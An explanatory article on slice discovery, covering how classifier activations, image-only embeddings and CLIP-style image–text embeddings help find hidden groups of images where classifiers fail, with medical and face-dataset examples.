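# Using CLIP and other image–text embeddings to find where image classifiers fail

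## Hidden groups of errors and why the choice of embedding matters

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "car" or "not a car". Developers usually judge a classifier by a single score across all their test images. A classifier can score well and still fail consistently on a group of images that nobody has labelled as such. Slice discovery is the automated search for these groups. Most slice discovery methods turn each test image into a vector and look for regions where errors are concentrated, so what they find depends on which network produces the vectors.

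The best-known case comes from chest X-rays. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a drain, which shows up on later X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied a classifier for ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the classifier's mistakes, noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain, then labelled the pneumothoraces in the test set by whether a drain was present. The classifier's AUC (the chance that it scores a random positive image above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It had apparently learned to treat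 the drain as evidence of the disease. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign, so the classifier did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

Some later classifiers have the same weakness, to varying degrees. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained on medical images and text together. Five did better on images with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision–recall score that corrects for how rare the disease is. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap for one of those five, MedCLIP, after training new linear classifiers on its image encoder (an AUC of 0.840 against 0.812). Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax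 from a more comprehensively trained network, which did not do meaningfully worse in any of their subgroups than it did overall. Classifiers can therefore avoid this failure, but a good overall score does not show that a particular classifier has avoided it.

### Why the usual checks miss such groups

Overall accuracy is a weighted average. If a group makes up a share *p* of the test images, and the classifier is right on a fraction *a* of the group and a fraction *b* of everything else, its overall accuracy is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. With *p* = 0.05, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.97, overall accuracy is about 0.95, so 50% accuracy on the small group lowers the total only a little over two points from 0.97. AUC is not a simple weighted average, but it is also dominated by larger groups, such as the 80% of pneumothoraces in the ChestX-ray14 test set that had a drain.

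Scoring the two groups separately would reveal the gap, but that requires knowing which images belong to which group. Chest X-ray datasets often include the patient's age and sex, but many do not record drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), which studies drains in another large public dataset, CheXpert, had to train a second network to recognise drains and then discard every image on which it was unsure. In ChestX-ray14, annotators marked drains by hand for 3,709 pneumothorax images, and a network labelled the images without pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images and found that three were labelled "no drain" although a drain was visible. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that such labels can be unreliable. Labelling drains also requires someone to suspect already that they affect the classifier's results.

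Reading the errors one by one needs no prior suspicion, and it is how the drain problem was found, but the reader has to recognise the pattern. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues) uses an off-the-shelf network to pick out cars among 50,000 photographs. The network has an AUC of 0.9977, and the article displays all 155 of its errors to show how hard it is to spot a trend by scrolling. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) measured this difficulty by asking 15 computer science students to describe groups of images on which an object detector failed. A description counted as correct if accuracy on matching images was at least 20 percentage points below the average for that object. The students' descriptions were correct 35% of the time for random samples of errors, and 49% and 73% of the time for groups assembled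 by two slice discovery methods. Only the difference between 35% and 73% was statistically significant, so the study supports the claim that grouping errors can help, but not that it always does.

Heat maps, the other common tool, colour the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier's output. They can confirm a suspicion very well, but are less helpful when the user does not know what to check. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to associate a white square in the corner with the class "automobile". On test images with the square, one kind of heat map peaked on it every time. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted signals such as a hospital tag or a blurred background in training images, and ran a blinded study with 200 people. Participants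 who were given no hint about the planted signal could not detect the classifier's reliance on it with any of the explanation methods tested, including heat maps.

Heat maps also don't reliably single out wrong decisions. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) examined 303,768 decisions from each of two classifiers. It used the classifier's own confidence to detect errors, then added a measure of how much the heat map concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011. Even a perfect heat map would explain only one image at a time, and somebody would still have to notice what hundreds of images had in common.

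### What counts as an error slice

A slice is a group of images that share a describable attribute: photographs of vintage cars, say, or X-rays of collapsed lungs without a drain. An error slice is a slice on which the classifier does markedly worse than elsewhere. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, make "markedly" precise with a margin ε. A slice *S* qualifies if

accuracy on *S* < accuracy outside *S* − ε,

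and in their experiments ε is ten percentage points. Johnson and colleagues used twenty, and compared the group with all images of the same object. Whether a group is an error slice therefore depends partly on a threshold that the investigator chooses.

The classifier must underperform on a discovered slice, and the slice's images must share an attribute that a person can recognise. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. The set of all misclassified images has an error rate of 100% but usually no common theme, while "photographs taken outdoors" has a clear theme, but the classifier may do perfectly well on it. The attribute must be recognisable because someone has to decide what to do about the slice. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives the example of a car detector that misses both car interiors and racing cars. A driverless-car company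 may not care about the interiors, but a Formula 1 broadcaster would care a great deal about the racing cars.

Meeting one requirement is also poor evidence of meeting the other. Johnson and colleagues found no significant association between how many images in a slice matched a participant's description and whether the detector did worse on images matching that description. They suspect that the algorithms favour the misclassified members of a group. For example, a method might return twenty stop signs in snow, nearly all of which the detector missed, and leave out many others that the detector found. A participant could then correctly describe the slice as "stop signs in snow" but wrongly conclude that the detector does poorly on snowy stop signs in general.

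Eyuboglu and colleagues sort error slices by cause, after surveying reported failures.

A rare slice arises when the training data contain few examples of some kind of image, such as photographs taken at night. Those few examples barely affect the total error that training minimizes, so the network may never learn to classify such images. In a hip-fracture dataset that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, one uncommon type made up 13% of the test fractures. The classifier detected 91.1% of these, compared with 98.1% of all fractures. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) cites skin-lesion classifiers that do worse on darker skin, which is scarce in their training images.

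A correlation slice arises when an attribute usually accompanies the label and the classifier comes to rely on it. In a constructed example from the introduction to Domino, most people with neckties in the training photographs also wore glasses. The resulting necktie detector correctly rejected 99.1% of people without a tie, but only 51.9% of those who had glasses and no tie. This reliance causes errors when either the attribute or the label appears without the other. The chest-drain classifier, for example, is at risk both on collapsed lungs without a drain and on lungs with a drain and no collapse.

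A noisy-label slice is a group of images whose training labels are wrong more often than those of other images. People labelling pictures of sandwiches may disagree about hot dogs, and a classifier trained on their answers will be unreliable on hot dogs. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a medical example in MURA, a set of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". Only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease were labelled abnormal, and the classifier's AUC was 0.76 on that disease, compared with 0.91 overall.

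These causes can overlap, and the list is probably incomplete. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also count subtle visual features as a cause. The hip-fracture classifier caught only 90% of fractures that were hard to see, but those fractures were also rare (38 of 643), so we can't separate the effects of subtlety and rarity with this data.

### Embedding, finding and describing

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier starts with the pixels and ends with a score for each class. An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a network uses to represent an image or a text, and it usually comes from a layer near the end. Each embedding is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where images that the network represents similarly are close together.

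Slice discovery usually has three steps. The investigator first embeds every labelled test image. An algorithm then searches the embedding space for regions where the classifier's errors are concentrated. Finally, a person or another program describes what the images in each region have in common. This approach is attractive because nobody has to name an attribute until the last step.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the chest X-rays. They used k-means (an algorithm that groups each point with the nearest of several centres) to divide the classifier's own vectors for the pneumothorax images into a few clusters, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster. A person comparing the two would have had a good chance of noticing the drains without suspecting them beforehand.

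In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used a more elaborate version of slice discovery to find a new pattern of errors in detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. After looking at the slices where the classifier performed best and worst, they suspected that cables from heart monitors explained the difference, and labelled 100 images from each slice to check. Among the sampled images without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of those from the worst slice and 10% of those from the best. Slice discovery meant they had to label only a few hundred images instead of the whole dataset.

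The first step can use any of three kinds of embedding. Classifier activations are the vectors in the last hidden layer of the classifier under study, from which it computes its class scores. Olesen and colleagues found that published methods use these most often. Image-only embeddings come from a separate network trained on images without text. Some of these networks were trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. BiT is a larger network of this sort, while DINO is trained without labels. Image–text embeddings come from networks trained to place matching images and texts close together, of which CLIP is the best known. A photograph can have quite different neighbours in each kind of embedding. For example, a man with glasses and no tie might lie among other people with glasses in one space and among other people without ties in another. Only the first arrangement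 would help reveal what is wrong with the necktie detector.

### Two questions about any embedding

The k-means experiment that separated the drains well had little success on MURA. Degenerative joint disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, a difference that a reviewer would be unlikely to notice. The embedding may not have captured the disease in a usable form, in which case a different embedding is needed. Or it may have captured the disease only weakly compared with other differences between the images, such as which joint they showed, so k-means split the images by those differences instead. In that case, a better clustering algorithm might find the disease in the same embedding.

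An algorithm can recover a slice from an embedding only if the embedding encodes the attribute that defines the slice, so this is the first thing to check. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that embeddings are generally at risk of omitting such attributes, because training encourages networks to ignore variation irrelevant to the task, and some of that variation causes errors. Without using an embedding, they group X-rays by how signal energy is spread across coarse and fine detail, and find that a classifier's performance varies more between these groups than between random ones. This does not show that an embedding would have missed the same failures, but the concern is reasonable.

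The embedding must also encode the attribute strongly enough for an algorithm to find it. Sourget and colleagues tried to predict patients' recorded race from the embeddings of six X-ray models. With CXR-CLIP, a linear classifier trained on race labels reached an AUC of 0.82, but a nearest-neighbour classifier, which judges each image by the images closest to it, reached only 0.55, barely better than guessing. Some direction in the embedding space therefore encoded race, but the distance between images barely reflected it. A slice discovery method has no race labels to identify that direction.

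## What a classifier's own activations keep and what they lose

A classifier's own activations can help locate its errors. The classifier already computes them for every image, so using them requires no outside model, which might represent X-rays or skin lesions poorly. Two early slice discovery methods, GEORGE and Spotlight, use these activations directly, as Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*.

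There is also an argument for using the classifier's own activations. If its accuracy differs between two groups within a class, their activations must be distributed differently, because the classifier computes its class scores from the activations alone (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020, *No Subclass Left Behind*). Suppose a class consists of two groups of equal size, and the classifier is right on 90% of the first and 60% of the second. Then 80% of its errors on that class come from the second group (0.4 out of 0.4 + 0.1), so a list of errors alone partly separates the groups.

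This guarantee covers only the difference between images the classifier gets right and images it gets wrong, and the developer can already list both. For slice discovery, the activations should also keep different kinds of error apart, but the guarantee doesn't cover this.

### GEORGE and Spotlight

Sohoni and colleagues designed their method, GEORGE, to improve a classifier's accuracy on its worst hidden group. The first half of the method is a search for such groups:

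1. Train a classifier on the ordinary labels and record the activations of each image.
2. Reduce each activation vector to one or two numbers. One option is UMAP, an algorithm that lays out points in fewer dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. The other is the "loss component", the position of the vector along the line perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary. This measures how far an image lies on the right or wrong side.
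3. Take each class separately and divide its images into clusters, trying every number from 2 to 10. Keep the version with the best silhouette score, which rewards clusters whose members are much closer to each other than to the next cluster.
4. If UMAP supplied the numbers, split each cluster into five pieces, and keep a piece as a new cluster if this improves the silhouette score of its images and the piece is not too small.

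GEORGE includes the last step because standard clustering often missed small clusters, which were frequently the rare groups that the classifier handled badly. It then trains a second classifier to minimize the average error on the cluster where that error is currently highest.

GEORGE worked well on a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, labelled "benign" or "malignant". About half the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. Images with and without patches fell into different clusters more than 99% of the time. In 70% of training runs, GEORGE also isolated benign lesions that doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose, a group that Sohoni and colleagues had not labelled in advance. These lesions made up at least 77% of one cluster and under 7% of every other. The classifier's AUC was 0.957 overall, but 0.875 when the benign images came only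 from the biopsy group.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, do not divide up the whole space. Their method searches for one region at a time where the classifier's loss is high. (The loss is the quantity that training minimizes, and it is largest for confident mistakes.) If image *i* has activations *x<sub>i</sub>* and loss *ℓ<sub>i</sub>*, a spotlight with centre *μ* and precision *τ* gives it the weight

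*k<sub>i</sub>* = max(1 − *τ*‖*x<sub>i</sub>* − *μ*‖², 0).

An image at the centre gets a weight of 1, and the weight falls to 0 with distance. The algorithm adjusts *μ* and *τ* to maximize the weighted average loss, Σ*k<sub>i</sub>ℓ<sub>i</sub>* / Σ*k<sub>i</sub>*, while keeping the total weight Σ*k<sub>i</sub>* above a minimum *S*. Without this minimum, the spotlight could shrink onto the single image with the highest loss. For images, d'Eon and colleagues set *S* to 2% of the dataset, after finding that much smaller spotlights showed no common theme and much larger ones were too broad.

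The search starts with a spotlight wide enough to cover every image, then narrows it in 5,000 small steps. To find another region, the algorithm reduces each image's loss in proportion to the weight the last search gave it, then repeats the search. A spotlight can include images from several classes, unlike a GEORGE cluster, which contains only one class.

d'Eon and colleagues tried both methods on a network that guessed gender from photographs of faces. Their five spotlights contained, in order, faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. In the three worst of GEORGE's six clusters, the images shared a gender label and little else. This comparison rests on the researchers' own reading of the images, and the results elsewhere were less clear. On chest X-rays, Spotlight picked out images with a letter "R" at the side and images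 with very high contrast, but both were about as easy to notice by looking at the images with the highest loss.

These successes show that activations can retain attributes that nobody asked the network to learn. They can also lose them.

### Training does not reward other attributes

A classifier's last step computes a score for each class by multiplying the activations by a set of weights and adding a constant. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, which varies along a single direction in the activation space. The face classifier above had 512 activations, so a change in any of the 511 directions perpendicular to that one leaves the prediction, and therefore the loss, the same. Training does not directly favor recording an attribute in those directions, such as whether a face is in profile, unless the attribute helps to predict the label.

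Training doesn't necessarily remove such attributes either. Sohoni and colleagues trained two small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. A convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns, placed the digits in clearly separate groups, although the labels never distinguished a 1 from a 3. A network that didn't scan this way separated them much less. So a network's design can affect whether it keeps an attribute that training doesn't reward. The starting point of training probably matters too. The classifiers for skin lesions began as networks trained on ImageNet, so some of what their activations record may be left over from that task.

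### Images of one class contract

Developers often continue training after a network classifies almost every training image correctly, because the loss can still fall. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found that during this phase the activation vectors of all training images in a class move towards the class's average, while the averages of different classes become equally distant from each other. They named this neural collapse.

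To measure the contraction, they compared the spread of images around their class averages with the spread of the averages themselves:

tr(Σ<sub>W</sub> Σ<sub>B</sub><sup>†</sup>) / *C*.

Here Σ<sub>W</sub> is the covariance within classes, Σ<sub>B</sub> is the covariance between class averages, *C* is the number of classes, † denotes a generalised inverse, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A value near zero means that activations vary very little within each class compared with the differences between classes. Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of network on seven datasets, including ImageNet. The measure fell during training and kept falling well after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images.

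If the collapse were complete, every old face would have the same vector, and no algorithm could separate old men from old women. The *C* class averages span only *C* − 1 dimensions, so a two-class network's activations would all lie on a single line. A misclassified image would lie towards the wrong end of this line whatever the reason for the mistake, so errors caused by poor lighting and by an unusual pose could end up in the same place.

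Classifiers rarely reach this point on the images that matter for slice discovery. Papyan and colleagues measured the contraction on training images, while developers usually look for error slices among new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that, in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the activations for test images did not collapse in the same way. Collapse is also gradual. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that signs of it appear before training error reaches zero and strengthen afterwards, so how much within-class detail remains depends partly on when training stops. d'Eon and colleagues stopped training their face classifier after two passes through the data, which may be one reason its activations still distinguished so many kinds of face.

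### Memorised images get unusual vectors

A network can also classify the few training images of a rare group correctly by memorising them. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) trained a network to label celebrities' faces as "old" or "young". They chose the training images so that old men outnumbered old women four to one (24,812 to 6,203), and young women outnumbered young men by the same ratio. The network made almost no errors on the training images, but on new images it was right for 90% of old men and only 54% of old women.

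Jain and colleagues argue that the network had probably memorised many of the older women in the training set, and that new photographs of older women would therefore get quite different vectors. Slice discovery on the training images would then be nearly useless, because they contain hardly any errors. In new images, older women may no longer occupy a consistent region. This would especially affect GEORGE, which fits its clusters to training images and then assigns validation images to them.

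Other studies support the claim that networks memorise rare groups. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that a small set of neurons had a large effect on training accuracy for minority groups but very little effect for majority groups. *FairDropout* (2025) took a sample of images of blond men from CelebA, the celebrity photographs that Jain and colleagues also used, and for each image switched off the neurons most responsible for its classification. In about 75% of cases, this improved test accuracy on the worst-performing group, which suggests that those neurons stored details of particular training images and did not help with new ones.

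The evidence that memorisation distorts the vectors is less direct. *Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data* (2022) compared average activations between training and test images. The Frobenius norm of the difference (the square root of the summed squares) was 2.36 for correctly classified test images and 12.42 for misclassified ones. In classes with few training examples, many of the strongest activations were about half as large on misclassified test images as on training images. This fits Jain and colleagues' account, but the study compared whole classes, not hidden groups within them. Misclassified images might also have weak activations simply because they are hard to recognise.

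### How much separation is enough

One way to measure how much of an attribute the activations lose is to check how well a threshold separates subgroups that differ in it. Suppose a class contains two subgroups of equal size, such as old men and old women. Along some direction in the activation space, each subgroup follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are a distance *d* apart. The best threshold is halfway between the means. The share of images on the correct side is then Φ(*d*/2), where Φ(*z*) is the fraction of a standard bell curve below *z*.

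For *d* = 2, this is Φ(1), or about 84%, and a person looking at images from each side would quickly notice that one side was mostly men. For *d* = 0.2, it is Φ(0.1), or about 54%, and the two sides would look almost the same. If training reduces the distance between the means from 2 to 0.2 while the spread stays at 1, that direction loses most of its usable information about gender.

Suppose instead that training shrinks the activations along this direction by a factor of ten. The means are now 0.2 apart, but the standard deviation has fallen to 0.1, so the means are still two standard deviations apart and a threshold still gets 84% of images right. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on images whose gender is known, can find this direction and predict gender as accurately as before the shrinking.

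A clustering algorithm has no gender labels, and usually splits images along the direction in which they vary most. Suppose a second, perpendicular direction records the angle of the head, with a standard deviation of 1. Before the shrinking, the variance along the gender direction is 2 (1 from the spread within each subgroup and 1 from the distance between them), against 1 for head angle. K-means with two clusters will therefore split the images by gender, with the same 84% accuracy. After the shrinking, the variance along the gender direction is only 0.02, so k-means will split the images by head angle, and each cluster will be about half men and half women. The X-ray model from which a linear classifier could predict patients' race but a nearest-neighbour classifier could not may be a real example.

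The example also shows that neural collapse does not by itself prevent clustering. If all variation within a class shrinks by the same factor, k-means applied to that class alone gives the same clusters. The attribute becomes hard to find only if the differences it causes shrink more than other differences between the images. This favours methods that cluster each class separately, as GEORGE does. Spotlight measures distance across all classes at once, so after a strong collapse its distances would mostly reflect which class an image resembles.

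In this two-direction example, one could rescale both directions to have equal variance. This is harder with real activations because an attribute is usually spread over many coordinates, so rescaling them one at a time may not make it easier to detect. Rescaling every direction to equal variance also enlarges hundreds of irrelevant ones.

### Blond men in CelebA

GEORGE's weakest result shows how much a different embedding can help. The task was to classify CelebA faces as blond or not blond, and only 6% of the blond faces in the training set were men. An ordinary classifier correctly labeled 95.7% of all test images but only 40.3% of the images of blond men.

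When Sohoni and colleagues clustered the classifier's activations, the best cluster captured at least 88% of the blond men in every run, but blond men made up as little as 14% of its images. A cluster with both these figures would contain over a third of all blond faces, most of them women. When they instead clustered embeddings from BiT, the large image-only network introduced earlier, the best cluster captured at least 68% of the blond men, and at least 93% of its images were blond men.

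| | Clusters from activations | Clusters from BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the cluster that is blond men (at least) | 14% | 93% |
| Share of blond men in the cluster (at least) | 88% | 68% |
| Original classifier's accuracy on its worst cluster (true worst group: 40.3%) | 56.7% | 33.9% |
| Worst-group accuracy after retraining with the clusters | 53.7% | 87.3% |

Retraining with the true group labels gave 89.3%, so the BiT clusters were almost as useful as the labels. The clusters also separated men from women among non-blond faces with about 95% accuracy.

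But the comparison is not quite a fair test of the two embeddings. According to the appendix of Sohoni and colleagues' paper, the activations run on CelebA used only the loss component, a single number per image, while the BiT run used all 2,048 numbers. The 14% may therefore greatly understate how well the classifier's full activations recorded gender. GEORGE chose the loss component automatically because it had a better silhouette score than UMAP, but this score was a poor guide because it also rated the BiT clusters below the activation clusters, even on CelebA.

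The result shows that blond men were hard to find along the line this classifier used to decide between "blond" and "not blond". A completely collapsed two-class network would have only such a line to search. The improvement did not come from text, since BiT learned from images alone. But the classifier's own activations gave better results than BiT on the other three datasets.

### A classifier must encode what misleads it

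Any attribute that changes a classifier's score must also change its activations, because the score is computed from them alone. If adding a chest drain to an X-ray changes the score for pneumothorax, for example, it must change the activations too. The same is true of glasses, which the necktie detector relies on. In principle, then, a classifier's own activations should be a good place to look for correlation slices. An outside model may never have learned to represent drains at all.

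But an attribute can affect the activations without being easy to pick out. The CelebA classifier presumably used gender, or something closely associated with it, as evidence about hair colour. Along its decision line, this evidence and the evidence from the hair add up to one number, so a clearly blond man and a woman with only slightly blond hair could receive the same value.

d'Eon and colleagues raise a related problem with Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land. A network can do well on the training images by recognising the background and ignoring the bird. Its activations would then mostly describe backgrounds, and waterbirds on land would lie among the many landbirds on land that the network classifies correctly. A spotlight could not easily single them out.

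Clustering each class separately partly avoids this, because a land background is unusual among waterbirds. In every run on Waterbirds, GEORGE found a cluster that contained at least 91% of the waterbirds on land. These birds made up at least 19% of that cluster, compared with 5% of all waterbirds, so the cluster was still far from pure.

A classifier's activations may not encode the attribute that defines a rare slice. For example, a network can fail on night-time photographs without using darkness as evidence for any class, so its activations need not encode darkness.

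## What training on images with text puts into an embedding

A caption such as "an empty street at night" indicates darkness whether or not darkness helps distinguish the classes. A network trained to match photographs with captions should therefore encode darkness, along with much else that people mention when they describe pictures.

### Matching images with captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The text encoder is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and the image encoder is often one too. The paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), describes a training set of 400 million images with accompanying text, which OpenAI gathered from the web using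 500,000 search queries. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of *N* image–caption pairs. OpenAI used 32,768.
2. Encode every image and every caption, and scale each vector to a length of 1.
3. Compute the cosine similarity *s<sub>ij</sub>* between each image *i* and each caption *j*. It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
4. Adjust both encoders to reduce a loss that is small when every image is much more similar to its own caption than to the others, and every caption to its own image.

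One half of the loss treats each image as a multiple-choice question with *N* captions as the possible answers:

*L*<sub>image</sub> = −(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log [ exp(*s<sub>ii</sub>*/*τ*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s<sub>ij</sub>*/*τ*) ].

The fraction in brackets is the probability the model assigns the correct caption. The other half, *L*<sub>text</sub>, does the same for each caption, with the *N* images as the possible answers, so its denominator is Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s<sub>ji</sub>*/*τ*). The full loss is the average of the two. Researchers call it contrastive because it compares each matching pair with mismatched ones.

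Suppose a batch has only three pairs, and the similarities partway through training are these:

| | "a man in glasses with an open collar" | "a man in a suit and tie" | "a dog on a beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the man with an open collar | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Photo of the man in a tie | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Photo of the dog | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

With *τ* = 0.1, the exponentials in the first row are 20.1, 12.2 and 1.6, which add up to 33.9. The correct caption gets a probability of 20.1/33.9 = 0.59, so the loss for this photo is −log 0.59 = 0.52. For the other two photos, the correct captions get probabilities of 0.79 and 0.88, for losses of 0.24 and 0.12, and *L*<sub>image</sub> is 0.30. In the columns, the correct photos get probabilities of 0.69, 0.72 and 0.86, and *L*<sub>text</sub> is 0.29. The full loss is about 0.29, compared with log 3 = 1.10 for guessing.

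The temperature *τ* controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The first photo's similarity to its own caption is only 0.05 higher than its similarity to the tie caption. This difference makes the correct caption 1.6 times as probable as the tie caption at *τ* = 0.1, but would make it 148 times as probable at *τ* = 0.01. CLIP adjusts *τ* during training, starting from 0.07 and never going below 0.01.

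Most of the remaining error on the first photo comes from confusing the two men. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) shows that the gradient of this loss for an image vector, which determines how training changes the vector, is a weighted sum of the text vectors in the batch. In the example, *L*<sub>image</sub> pulls the first photo's vector towards its own caption with a weight of 0.41, and pushes it away from the tie caption with a weight of 0.36 and from the dog caption with a weight of 0.05. The pull and push nearly cancel for anything the first two captions share, such as the presence of a man. Training therefore changes the vector mainly according to how those captions differ, which is in glasses, collars and ties, whereas a classifier trained only to recognise men would have nothing left to learn from these two photos.

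The same calculation shows that training only weakly constrains how an image vector varies in directions that no text vector uses, so CLIP may not encode what captions leave out. CLIP can also lose some details that captions include. *SuperCLIP* (2025) found that it often overlooks fine-grained attributes. Still, captions cover many more directions than the single one that determines a two-class classifier's prediction.

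OpenAI never released CLIP's training set, so outsiders cannot check, for example, how often its captions mention a person's age. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes how later researchers trained open versions, either by reconstructing the search queries or by using LAION, a public collection filtered with the original CLIP. Newer models also use a different loss. SigLIP 2, which Xia and Liu (2026) describe in *CLIP → SigLIP 2* as a modern encoder built on the same alignment idea, scores each image–caption pair separately instead of comparing captions with each other.

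### Why captions should help with error analysis

A photograph labelled only "old" or "young" for an age classifier might have a caption that mentions that a woman is laughing, that she is holding a child, or that they are in a garden. Any of these details could define an error slice, and training on captions favours embeddings that encode all of them.

Captions also suit slice discovery, because a slice must have an attribute that a person can recognise, and captions consist largely of attributes that people thought worth mentioning. Eyuboglu and colleagues designed Domino around this idea. They argue that training with text gives image embeddings the semantic information needed to find groups with a recognisable theme.

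The benefit depends on what the captions contain. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* by writing artificial captions for COCO, a set of about 120,000 photographs with labels for the objects in each. They trained CLIP-style networks on the captioned photographs, then measured how well linear classifiers on the resulting embeddings labeled images from other datasets. Average accuracy was 59.2% when the captions named every object, 57.7% when they left some out, and 56.6% when they also used varying words for the same object. Accuracy rose back to about 59% when training used several incomplete captions for each image, perhaps because one caption could supply what another omitted.

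Captions from the web are often less informative than this. People who post a photograph rarely describe what anyone can see in it, so the text may be a joke or a place name instead. Santurkar and colleagues estimated that one image with a purpose-written COCO caption was worth about five images with titles from the photo-sharing site Flickr. CLIP's 400 million pairs may be enough to make up for poor captions.

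An experiment on birds also suggests that training on captions makes a network focus on what the captions describe. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, started with two copies of the same image encoder. They trained one to name the species in a photograph and the other to help a language model write its caption, then trained both to name species. Heat maps for the caption-trained copy were more concentrated on annotated parts of the bird, such as the beak and wings, and less on the background, although that copy was no more accurate. The captions described the birds in detail but never mentioned the background. Focusing less on the background is helpful for recognising birds but could be a drawback for slice discovery, where a developer may need to learn that a classifier fails on waterbirds photographed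 on land.

CLIP also has an advantage that doesn't depend on captions. It was trained separately from the classifier under study and without that classifier's labels, so it can't share the kind of memorisation that Jain and colleagues suspected in their age classifier. CLIP may have memorised some of its own training images, but there is no reason for those to be the images the classifier gets wrong.

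### Attributes as directions

In many embeddings, changing one attribute of an image shifts its vector in roughly the same direction, whatever else the image shows. If the shift from "young" to "old" is the same for men and women, adding it to a young woman's vector gives approximately an old woman's vector. A linear classifier could then tell men and women apart within the class "old", because their vectors would differ by a fixed shift.

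Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, explain why CLIP's loss favours this arrangement. The probability that the model gives to a caption with vector *u*, for an image with vector *v*, is proportional to exp(*u*·*v*/*τ*). Take four captions that combine "old" or "young" with "man" or "woman", and suppose that, for any given image, the model's judgement of age is independent of its judgement of gender. The odds of "old man" against "young man" must then equal the odds of "old woman" against "young woman". Taking logarithms gives

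(*u*<sub>old man</sub> − *u*<sub>young man</sub>)·*v* = (*u*<sub>old woman</sub> − *u*<sub>young woman</sub>)·*v*

for every image. If the image vectors span the whole space, the two differences in brackets must be equal, so ageing shifts the text vector by the same amount for both genders. This derivation concerns text vectors, but the loss treats images and texts alike, so a similar argument applies to images.

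Independence is only an approximation. The phrase "green house", for instance, can suggest a glasshouse, so "green" doesn't always modify "house" the way it modifies "bike". Trager and colleagues tested the approximation by replacing the vector for each attribute–object caption with the sum of an attribute vector and an object vector. On MIT-States, a set of photographs of objects in various conditions, this reduced 28,175 vectors to 360, and accuracy at naming both the attribute and the object rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. On a set of shoe photographs, accuracy fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. The sums therefore did about as well as the original vectors, but accuracy was low with both.

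They also used CLIP to classify CelebA faces by hair colour, comparing each photograph with captions. When they averaged the vector for each hair colour over captions that mentioned men and women, accuracy on the worst group rose from 72.8% to 83.9%, while average accuracy fell by two points. On Waterbirds, averaging over land and water backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 45.3% to 64.6%. One would expect these gains if gender and background contribute fairly separate parts of the vectors.

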